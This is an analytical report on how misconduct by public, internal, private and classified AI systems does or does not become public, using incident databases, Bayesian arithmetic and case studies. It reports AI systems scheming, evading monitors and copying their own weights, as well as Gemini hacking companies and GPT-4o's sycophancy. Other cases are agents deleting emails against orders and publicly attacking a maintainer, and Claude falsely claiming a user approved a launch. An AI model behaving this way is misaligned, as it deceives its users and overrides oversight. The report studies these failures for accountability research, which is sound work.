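# Secret AI systems: how misconduct by private and military AI comes to light, or does not

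## What is a secret AI system, and what can be hidden about it?

A secret AI system is one whose existence, capabilities or conduct the public does not know about. It can be a model that a well-known company built and keeps for its own staff, a system that a private firm runs without selling anything, or a classified tool that an armed force operates.

The best-known cases of AI misconduct come from a small group of companies. Misconduct here means harmful or unauthorised action, whether by an AI system or by people using one. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* covers incidents that came to light between July and September 2026. The developers it names are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all offer AI products to the public. Their systems may behave worst, or these may just be the developers that journalists, researchers and customers can watch. If the second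 explanation is right, the lack of similar stories about other developers is poor evidence that their systems behave well.

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, applies this second reading to Chinese developers in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The technical papers that Chinese labs published in 2026 describe AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheating on tests and crashing internal machines. Colville reports that none of the papers discloses an attack on an outside party and that no independent evaluator has produced evidence of one, but does not find this reassuring. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and many of the labs have no whistleblower policy. The United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring public disclosure either,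 so the two countries differ in degree.

How much an outsider can infer from hearing nothing depends on how likely misconduct is to be reported. Suppose an observer starts with some odds that a system has seriously misbehaved in the past year, and then hears no report of it. If such misconduct would become public nine times in ten, silence should cut those odds to a tenth of what they were. If it would become public one time in twenty, silence should leave the odds at 95 per cent of what they were. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores false reports. The argument does not imply that hidden systems behave worse than visible ones, and it is only as reliable as the estimate of how often misconduct by a given kind of system would become public.

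### Existence, capability and conduct

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do, or how the company uses them. This report broadens the last item to cover everything a system has done, and so distinguishes three things that can be secret: a system's existence, its capabilities, and its actions.

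The most basic fact that can be hidden about an AI system is its existence. Until late March 2026, the public did not know that Anthropic had a model more capable than any it had released. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that the company acknowledged the model, called Mythos, only after an accidental data leak. The model was only partly secret, since some early-access customers were already testing it.

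A public AI system can also have secret capabilities. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of image generators in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The versions that developers release refuse certain requests and filter others. A "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with every request, can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who do not know that such a version exists are easier to fool, because they have less reason to distrust suspicious pictures.

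An AI system's conduct can be secret even when the model and its abilities are publicly known. Google's Gemini is a well-known product, but Google did not confirm until 18 September 2026, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model had hacked three companies during a test in May. The discovery lag, counted here from the event to its disclosure, was about four months.

Hiding a system's existence does not hide its effects. If an unknown AI system breaks into a company's servers, the company can see the break-in but not what caused it. It also matters who the system is hidden from. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the first AI to match the best humans at every cognitive task would by default stay secret for some months. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the latest systems could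 do, so most employees would be outsiders too. Some uses of a system may be hidden even from its developer. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* advises readers to assume that a developer cannot see all the ways its own staff use its models, unless it says otherwise.

### Four settings, from the most visible to the least

AI systems deployed publicly, meaning to customers or the general public, are the easiest to observe because anyone with an account can try them. Kwon and Casper list the resulting sources of information: the product's release, user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' attention.

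A known company may also have models that it has not released. Internal deployment is the use of a system inside the organisation that built it, and it includes models that the organisation never releases. Outsiders can question the company, but they cannot try the model. Kwon and Casper write that internal deployment generates none of the signals that a product does, and that information comes out only when the company chooses. The incidents of 2026 show that this is too strong where a model can reach the internet. Colville points out that when OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the public learned of it from Hugging Face before OpenAI published its own account.

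A private operator with no public product is even less visible. The operator is whoever runs a system, which may not be the developer that trained it. Safe Superintelligence comes close to this description by choice, having announced that its only product will be a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) infer that the company will very likely keep every earlier system it builds in-house. Safe Superintelligence has at least made its existence public, but an operator that downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can copy and run on their own machines, does not need to tell anyone it exists.

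The last category is classified military and intelligence systems, where secrecy is a legal duty as well as a commercial preference. Sullivan argues, as summarised in the newsletter *Daily Planet*, that civilian AI faces public scrutiny and lawsuits when it fails, while classification and state-secret privileges shield military AI from both. This general argument about institutions does not establish how any particular system has behaved. In one partly visible case, OpenAI has a publicly known contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, but according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), it is unclear how the work involves AI.

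The ranking is by visibility to the general public. Officials with security clearance may know much more about a classified system than anyone outside a secretive private firm knows about its systems. A model's place in the ranking can also change. Anthropic put its first Mythos-class model on general release on 9 June 2026, as Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported, about eleven weeks after the leak.

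### Misconduct by the system and misconduct by people

METR distinguishes two kinds of internal danger. The first is that employees use a powerful model for their own ideological or practical ends. The second is that the model pursues goals nobody gave it. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) to machines outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it.

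Whether a person misuses an AI system or the system itself misbehaves affects who could report it. A person who misuses a system knows about it and probably wants to keep it quiet, though colleagues may notice. When the system itself misbehaves, nobody might know. Stix and colleagues, who work mostly at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, are most concerned about what they call scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend while appearing to do as they wish. A company could then honestly report that it had seen no problem even though there was one.

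Many cases would fall between the two. Kwon and Casper describe an employee who is allowed to change an internal system's standing instructions. The employee might make the system act harmfully on purpose, or by accident through a badly written prompt. To an outsider, the two events could look identical, and both could look like a system acting on its own.

### Detection, attribution and disclosure

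The public learns of misconduct only after detection, attribution and disclosure. Detection means someone notices that something harmful or unauthorised has happened. Attribution means someone traces the event to an AI system and its operator. Disclosure means the traced event becomes public.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an event and a public incident database. Someone must detect the event, attribute it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. Biases at the different filters multiply. If detection, attribution and disclosure each let through half of the events that reached them, one event in eight would become public. The value of silence depends on this likelihood.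 Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the basic errors in reading incident counts.

An operator's own monitoring can detect problems, and so can the people affected. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 recorded incidents and found that internal monitoring had caught 24 of them, or 5 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because the study drew on a public database, which probably misses many incidents that companies find and fix before they become public. Internal monitoring still has gaps. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four.

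Outsiders can attribute an AI system's activity before its operator acknowledges it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes outside researchers tracing the activity of AI agents across the open web in September 2026, when OpenAI had acknowledged only one of the cases, the one on a German wiki. The researchers could do this because the agents had left marks on websites that anyone could read. Outsiders cannot trace activity when the evidence is only in the operator's own logs.

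Even the most visible developers often fail to disclose incidents. Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got around monitors and safeguards. Most of the results are not public. The same sources say most of the incidents are not known to have caused tangible harm, so the figure shows how much goes unpublished, not how much damage the public has missed. *Deviant Machines* borrows a term from criminology, the "dark figure" of offences that never enter the record, and argues that it arises because the organisation that runs the agent also decides what to log, how to label it and when to publish. Visible developers therefore provide only a partial record, though this is still better than what hidden operators provide, which may be nothing.

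### The arguments of METR and Apollo Research

Two publications raised concerns about unreleased models in early 2025, before the incidents of 2026 provided examples. METR's post of January 2025 criticises safety policies that centre on testing a model shortly before its public release. METR argues that such testing suits cars, toys and medical devices because the main risk is to consumers, who use these products only after they go on sale. A powerful AI model can harm other people while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and it may act on unintended goals during internal use or even during training. Testing just before release is too late to prevent any of this. The risk of theft is also the hardest to remove, because a company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its staff from using it, but somebody can steal the weights as long as they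 exist. In METR's view, secrecy makes matters worse because the public bears a risk without knowing of it or consenting to it. METR recommends earlier testing and forecasting of capabilities, tighter security, monitoring of internal use, published policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

METR concedes in its notes that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives some protection against theft, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have not heard of. Openness therefore increases the risk of theft while reducing the other dangers METR describes. METR says companies should publish how they make decisions and what dangerous capabilities they find, but should not have to publish everything about the model or do so immediately.

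In April 2025, Stix and colleagues noted that the most advanced AI systems will exist inside the companies that build them before they exist anywhere else. They gave two reasons why companies might keep them there. A system that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more as an internal workforce than as a product, and a company that expects the winner to take the whole market benefits from hiding its best model from rivals. Inside the company, the system may run with weaker safeguards and wider permissions than customers would ever get, including access to the code and computers used to train its successors. Each generation could then speed up work on the next. In a rough calculation, they supposed that AI algorithms normally become three times as efficient every year, so that the same performance needs a third of the computing, and that an internal system raises this to nine times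 a year. A normal year's progress would then take half a year, because 9^(1/2) = 3. They described this as tripling the rate of progress, though measured by the calendar it is a doubling. Because the gains come from software, they would not require a surge in hardware purchases that could alert outsiders, and Stix and colleagues concluded that such a run of progress might give no externally visible warning. They feared that humans could lose control of the system, or that a few people could gain hidden power through it.

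The first steps of the argument have some factual support, but not much, as the paper acknowledges. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and Meta used TestGen-LLM, a code-generating system, only in-house, for Instagram and Facebook. The paper's account of internal safeguards and permissions is mostly conjecture, because companies had published almost nothing about them. Mythos was a later example of a leading model that existed before the public knew of it. It fits the part of the argument about commercial motives less well, because Anthropic said it held the model back over its skill at finding security weaknesses, and by June the company was selling access to a model of the same class.

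## Why would the known cases come mostly from visible developers?

The argument that most known misconduct comes from visible developers because outsiders can watch them has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is:

1. The public learns of an AI system's misconduct only if outsiders can observe its developer.
2. Outsiders cannot observe some developers, such as secretive private firms and armed forces.
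3. So the public never learns of misconduct by those developers' systems.

The weak form is:

1. The public learns of an AI system's misconduct far more often if outsiders can observe its developer.
2. Some developers are much harder to observe than others.
3. So most known cases would come from visible developers even if every developer's systems misbehaved equally often.

Both forms apply equally to an operator that runs a model somebody else trained.

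Misconduct can come to light even when the developer is not visible, because people can notice harm without knowing who caused it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers compile mostly from news reports. In May 2024, 23 of its 657 incidents listed the organisation using the AI as "unknown". Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video, and found that most of them harmed people or groups who were not using the system. A system with no customers can therefore still have victims who complain. These examples are consistent with known cases coming mostly from visible developers, but the rest of the argument depends on how large the difference in visibility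 is.

### From event to public record

Of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues place between an event and a public database, detection, attribution and disclosure are probably where visible and hidden operators differ most. For these three, the multiplication is:

chance of publicity = chance of detection × chance of attribution once detected × chance of disclosure once attributed

Suppose that 100 harmful events happen in each of three settings. All the figures in this table are invented.

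| Setting | Detection | Attribution | Disclosure | Chance of publicity | Events on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.504 | about 50 |
| Internal system | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.027 | about 3 |
| Classified system | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.0048 | about 0.5 |

Public products, internal systems and classified systems have the same number of events, but public products account for about 94 per cent of those on record. Someone relying only on the record would conclude that public products misbehave about 19 times as often as internal systems and about 100 times as often as classified ones.

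In this example, low disclosure reduces the internal operator's number of events on record more than poor monitoring does. If the operator improved its monitoring to detect as much as the public does, the number would rise from about 3 to about 7. If it instead kept its poor monitoring but disclosed as readily as the makers of public products, the number would rise to about 19. Different assumptions reverse the result. If an AI system concealed its actions so well that the chance of detection fell to 0.01, fewer than one event in 100 would become public even if the operator disclosed everything it knew.

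The table also ignores differences between events in the same setting. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include harm that is sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, especially when the victims speak English and have the means to complain. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and a fatal self-driving car crash. They contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is real, but nobody can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

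They give a moderate chance of inclusion to terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security reasons. That is higher than the invented figure for classified systems, but the two are not quite comparable, because a terrorist attack usually has witnesses and a failure inside a classified system may not. A failure without witnesses would be closer to their low-probability cases, in which the operator has reasons to stay quiet and little or no record exists.

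### How much silence proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts an exact figure on the value of silence. Let p be the probability, before any news, that an operator had one incident last year, and let q be the chance that such an incident would become public. Silence can come about in two ways. Either there was an incident and it stayed hidden, which has probability p(1 − q), or there was no incident, which has probability 1 − p. The probability of an incident given silence is the first of these divided by their sum:

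P(incident | silence) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

If the starting probability is 50 per cent and the chance of publicity is one half, the formula gives 0.25 / 0.75, so a year of silence lowers the probability to 33 per cent. If the chance of publicity is 0.005, roughly that of the classified system in the table, the formula gives 0.4975 / 0.9975, or 49.9 per cent, so a year of silence is almost no evidence about that operator.

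Silence is stronger evidence against many incidents than against a few. If each incident independently has a chance q of becoming public, the chance that all n stay hidden is (1 − q)^n. With the invented chances in the table, this falls below one in twenty after 5 incidents with a public product, 110 with an internal system and 623 with a classified one. An observer who hears nothing about a company's internal systems could therefore reasonably doubt that they had caused several hundred incidents, but could not rule out a dozen. Assuming independence may overstate how much silence shows, however. If one decision to classify a programme hides all its incidents, total silence is likely however many there were.

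### What the incident databases miss

Nobody can directly measure how many events stay hidden, but studies of incident databases show how events get recorded. Most routes depend on someone outside the organization being able to see something.

Known cases reach public databases mainly through the press. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit cases they happen to read about in articles. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a larger monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. The monitor may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so a case that stays in the news for months can count more than once. This probably inflates the totals for well-known developers, whose cases get the longest coverage.

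The group recording incidents is also small. Agarwal and Nene found that seven submitters, one of them a collective "anonymous" entry, had supplied over 70 per cent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The reports came mostly from American and British outlets, led by the *Guardian*. In a second database, AIAAIC, 46.9 per cent of incidents were from the United States, followed by the United Kingdom with 6.5 per cent.

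Reliance on news leaves predictable gaps. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that technical incidents without dramatic harm are especially likely to be missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, makes a similar point about harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which rarely involve a single event to report. All of its cases came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contains a child's own account. Li and colleagues add that databases may under-report problems that companies find during design, development and testing, because companies have no incentive or duty to publish them. This gap matters most for secret systems, because much of an unreleased model's activity takes place during development and testing.

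Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a news-based database with a compulsory one. The US road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it received 526 reports about automated driving systems in 2024 and 975 in 2025. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the news-based AI Incident Database for crashes on US roads that caused injury or property damage, they found four full matches in each year. That is fewer than one in 100 of the reported crashes, and the number stayed flat while the compulsory count rose by 85 per cent. The two searches do not cover exactly the same events, and most of the increase came from crashes that damaged only property, which newspapers have little reason to cover. Still, the database recorded very few crashes even though these cars operate on public streets, so for minor incidents the 50 per cent chance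 of publicity in the invented example is probably far too high even for public products.

Cases also become known because researchers have access to the products. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of failures and weaknesses involving AI agents. Of these, 285 were either research demonstrations or responsible disclosures, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it to the vendor so that the vendor can fix it. Only 5 of the 285 involved actual harm. Researchers can rarely produce such records for systems they cannot reach, so almost three-fifths of the registry depends largely on access that hidden operators do not give. One diligent publisher can also shift the registry's figures. In its main group of 336 records, a single website was the source of 75, and removing them raised the share involving actual harm from 24 to 31 per cent.

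Epidemiologists can sometimes use the overlap between two lists of cases to estimate how many cases both lists missed. If two independent surveys each find 100 cases and 50 of them are the same, each survey has probably caught about half, which suggests a total of 200. Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among their 602 candidate records, but they warn that these cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found. Their sources overlap and are not random samples. An event known only to the operator cannot appear on any list, so the lists could overlap heavily and look almost complete while missing every such event.

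Even a recorded incident may be hard to explain. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, found that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. They want developers to keep activity logs and share them with investigators. Without such records, outsiders may know that something went wrong but not whether the model, its instructions or a user caused it.

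Aviation, which AI researchers often hold up as a model of incident reporting, has gaps too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57 per cent of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report, although international rules govern such investigations. It also cites research showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became rarer. A database based on press reports could therefore misrepresent the trend as well as the total.

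### What companies tell their investors

Company filings might fill some of these gaps, since they do not depend on journalists. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, which allowed a comparison.

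| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and in the next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

A company admits much less by naming a type of risk than by reporting an incident. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

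The filings covered the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The law explains much of this difference, because it requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which includes harm to other people only if it may cost the company money. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, but its parent company, Alphabet, did not name that type of risk in any filing before or after. However, the share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had not disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026.

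Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 per cent of the matched incidents. The study exaggerates this concentration because it could match only companies that file with the regulator, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no such company. It leaves out OpenAI, for example, because it is a private company, though OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. In the broader and older snapshot that Agarwal and Nene studied, no company accounted for more than 6 per cent of incidents, and the six named most often made up about 24 per cent together. The databases do concentrate on large, well-known firms, but how much depends heavily on which incidents researchers count.

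Allmendinger and colleagues started from public incidents, so they could not count those that neither the press nor the companies had mentioned. Their result still gives little reason to expect operators to disclose what journalists miss. The companies almost never reported the incidents, even though they had legal duties to their investors and the incidents were already known. A private operator may have no such duty and may receive no press attention.

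### Do visible developers just run more AI?

Visible developers may appear more often in the record because they cause more incidents. They serve more people and run more systems, so more can go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues make a related point about all incident counts, which combine the amount of use, the harm per use and the chance that anyone reports it. Written as an equation:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × chance of publicity

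The record shows only the result of this multiplication. In the invented example, public products had about 19 times as many recorded events as internal systems because their events were more likely to become public. The record would have looked the same if events from both had been equally likely to become public, but public products had been used about 19 times as much. Both explanations are probably partly true.

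*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares the growth of recorded AI incidents with the growth of AI use. The incident index combines news-based records, lawsuits and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about abuse of their services. The use index combines numbers of users, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew to 3.8 times their starting level, while use grew to about 19 times. Recorded incidents therefore fell relative to use, either because the systems became more reliable or because a smaller share of their failures was recorded. The data cannot fully separate these explanations.

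The evidence is thin because it has only three annual data points and compares years rather than developers. Trout also works for a company that insures AI agents and so has a commercial interest in how risky they appear. The paper warns that companies that invest more in finding violations will report more of them. A careful developer that publishes its findings can therefore look worse than a careless one that does not search.

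Answering the objection properly would take both a count of incidents and an estimate of how much the systems are used. Both exist for self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 78 million miles in the United States in 2024 and 156 million in 2025. Reported crashes rose by 85 per cent, slightly less than the distance driven, so the increase came from more driving rather than more dangerous driving. They could work this out because companies must report crashes and estimates of mileage exist. Outsiders usually have neither figure for a secret AI system.

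The objection does give a reason to start with a lower estimate for hidden operators that run little AI. Someone who thinks an operator rarely uses AI might put the probability of an incident at 5 per cent instead of 50. But a lower starting estimate does not make silence more informative. If an incident has a 0.005 chance of becoming public, a year without news lowers the estimate only from 5 to about 4.98 per cent.

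### Could the argument justify any suspicion?

A lack of reports does not rule out an incident, but a critic cannot treat it as evidence of one. Under the formula, as long as an operator with nothing to hide would also be silent, hearing nothing can only lower the probability of an incident or leave it unchanged. A critic who suspects a secretive organisation needs other evidence, such as how similar models behave when people can watch them. That evidence is an imperfect guide, since a hidden system may have different tasks and permissions.

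Silence can raise suspicion when an innocent operator would probably have spoken. Suppose a company without incidents publishes a clean audit four times in five, a company that has had an incident never does, and half of all incidents become public anyway. If the probability that a company has had an incident starts at 50 per cent, and an observer sees neither an audit nor a report of an incident, it rises to 71 per cent, because 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10) = 0.71. An operator that never comments on its systems gives no such clue. Classified programmes come closest to this, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

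The weak form of the argument can also be tested. It predicts that records opened by compulsory reporting, a leak or declassification will often contain incidents that the public had not heard about. The crash reports on self-driving cars fit this prediction. If inspectors found no misconduct in the thorough logs of several secretive operators, observers should lower their estimates of misconduct by similar operators. Finding none in poor logs would be much weaker evidence, because the operators themselves might have missed it.

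## How do publicly available AI systems give themselves away?

The users of a public AI system see far more of its behaviour than its testers do. In April 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to a copy of its post on Longterm Wiki. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million. A company that tests it in 10,000 conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. If 500 million users had one conversation each, it would happen about 500 times. Users would still have to recognise the behaviour as a fault and tell someone.

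Anyone with an account can then check the complaint. They can repeat the query, reword it, and compare the answer with one from an older version or a rival product, which helps to distinguish a recurring problem from a one-off mistake. In one such test in 2025, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Outsiders can make these comparisons only while the company keeps the version they are testing running.

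Journalists can probe a product in the same way, and rival developers have a commercial reason to. A public product also has a named owner, so reporters know whom to question and regulators know whom to pursue. If the company refuses to answer, reporters can publish that fact.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had expected the change to be subtle and had not proactively announced it, so users had to work out from the answers that the model had changed.

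Some of OpenAI's expert testers were the first to notice a problem. They said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because these results were favourable.

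The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that users soon complained. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

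OpenAI first explained the problem publicly on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called the explanation relatively thin and said that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. The fuller account, published on 2 May, disclosed the testers' doubts and a likely cause. OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believes that the extra reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

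OpenAI's account does not include the date of the first user complaint, so it does not show whether users or the company's own monitoring identified the sycophancy first. Without public pressure, the company might still have withdrawn the update, but it would have had much less reason to publish its testers' doubts.

### Grok, July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to users in public on the social network X. On the night of 7 July 2025, an xAI update accidentally restored some old instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler".

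Outsiders documented the problem the same day. PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reproduces an 8 July post in which an account called AF Post pointed out that Grok was praising Hitler. Other users came close to identifying the cause. According to CBS News, they noticed that Grok had misidentified a person and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok acknowledged the mistake several times but then kept making antisemitic comments.

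The update was live for 16 hours, which means xAI disabled the chatbot at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. By 4:30 p.m., less than 18 hours after the faulty update, the company had posted its first statement and Engadget had added it to a story already online, *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* (2025). Neither X nor xAI replied to NPR, whose *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also mentions that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission and that Turkey had blocked some access to Grok.

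Users probably noticed before xAI did. In its first statement, xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's millions of users with helping it find problems quickly. DW also reports that the company acted after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. A longer statement from xAI, late on Friday 11 July, said the company had "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July but did not say who had seen them first.

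In that second statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, xAI apologised and said its staff had run experiments on Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. One line told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremists. xAI also published the new system prompt, so outsiders could read the current instructions.

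Grok's failure became a scandal within a day partly because Grok replies in public. Anyone could read its answers and take screenshots, which survived when xAI deleted the posts. ChatGPT's conversations are private unless a user shares them. Grok's praise for Hitler was also easier to recognise as a fault than ChatGPT's flattery, because flattery is a matter of degree.

Because both products were public, people the company had not chosen could observe them and speak about them without its permission. They could establish that the products had misbehaved, but could only guess why.

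### Counting the complaints on X

For *Scheming in the wild*, published in April 2026, three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, used such complaints as a method of detection by searching X for posts that showed AI systems scheming. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which is either covert or misaligned (contrary to what users or developers want) but not both, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

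The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post qualified if it mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The researchers wanted transcripts because they show what the system wrote as well as what the user thought of it. Shared links are harder to forge than screenshots, but they do not cover agents working outside a chat window.

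| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
| After a cheap language model removed clearly unrelated posts | 183,420 |
| After a stronger model scored the evidence at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| After the researchers merged reports of the same incident | 698 |

The researchers told the cheap model to keep borderline posts, but told the stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error if that was equally plausible. Experiments did not count, and a score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that clearly showed misaligned or covert behaviour, though the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor.

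Most of the 698 incidents only just qualified, with 516 scoring 5, 152 scoring 6, 29 scoring 7 and one scoring 8. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. In a more typical case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude wrote a message approving the launch of a website, launched the site, and then claimed that the user had written the approval.

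Most of the harm was minor or reversible. In one of the exceptions, an agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' submissions. According to the paper, some of the worst damage may have come from misunderstood instructions rather than scheming.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, on a scale that corrects for chance and puts perfect agreement at 1. This is good, but 52 posts are too few to measure a small error rate, and even a small error rate matters when genuine cases are rare. The true error rate is unknown, but if Claude wrongly passed just 0.2 per cent of the irrelevant posts among the 183,420, about 365 of the 895 would be false alarms.

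Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so a general increase in complaining cannot easily explain the whole rise. But several new, more capable agents came out during those months, and more people may have been using them or posting good evidence of their failures. Without the total number of conversations, the researchers could not say whether the systems had become more likely to misbehave.

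The centre recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 since the start of the year, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. July's total, which news reports described as a surge, is slightly below the 319 recorded in the month to mid-March, so if the centre's method has not changed, its monthly counts have not risen steadily since then. The centre's counts are still far larger than those of the AI Incident Database, which added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

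*Scheming in the wild* argues that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the 698 it counted. Many users never post about odd behaviour, and less technical ones may not recognise it. The search also covered only X, where technology professionals are over-represented, so it probably found too many coding failures relative to failures in health care, education or government. The researchers say that only developers' internal monitoring data could show how much they missed. Their argument about the total is convincing, but forged or misjudged posts inflate the count, so 698 is not a firm minimum.

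### Where public use fails to reveal a fault

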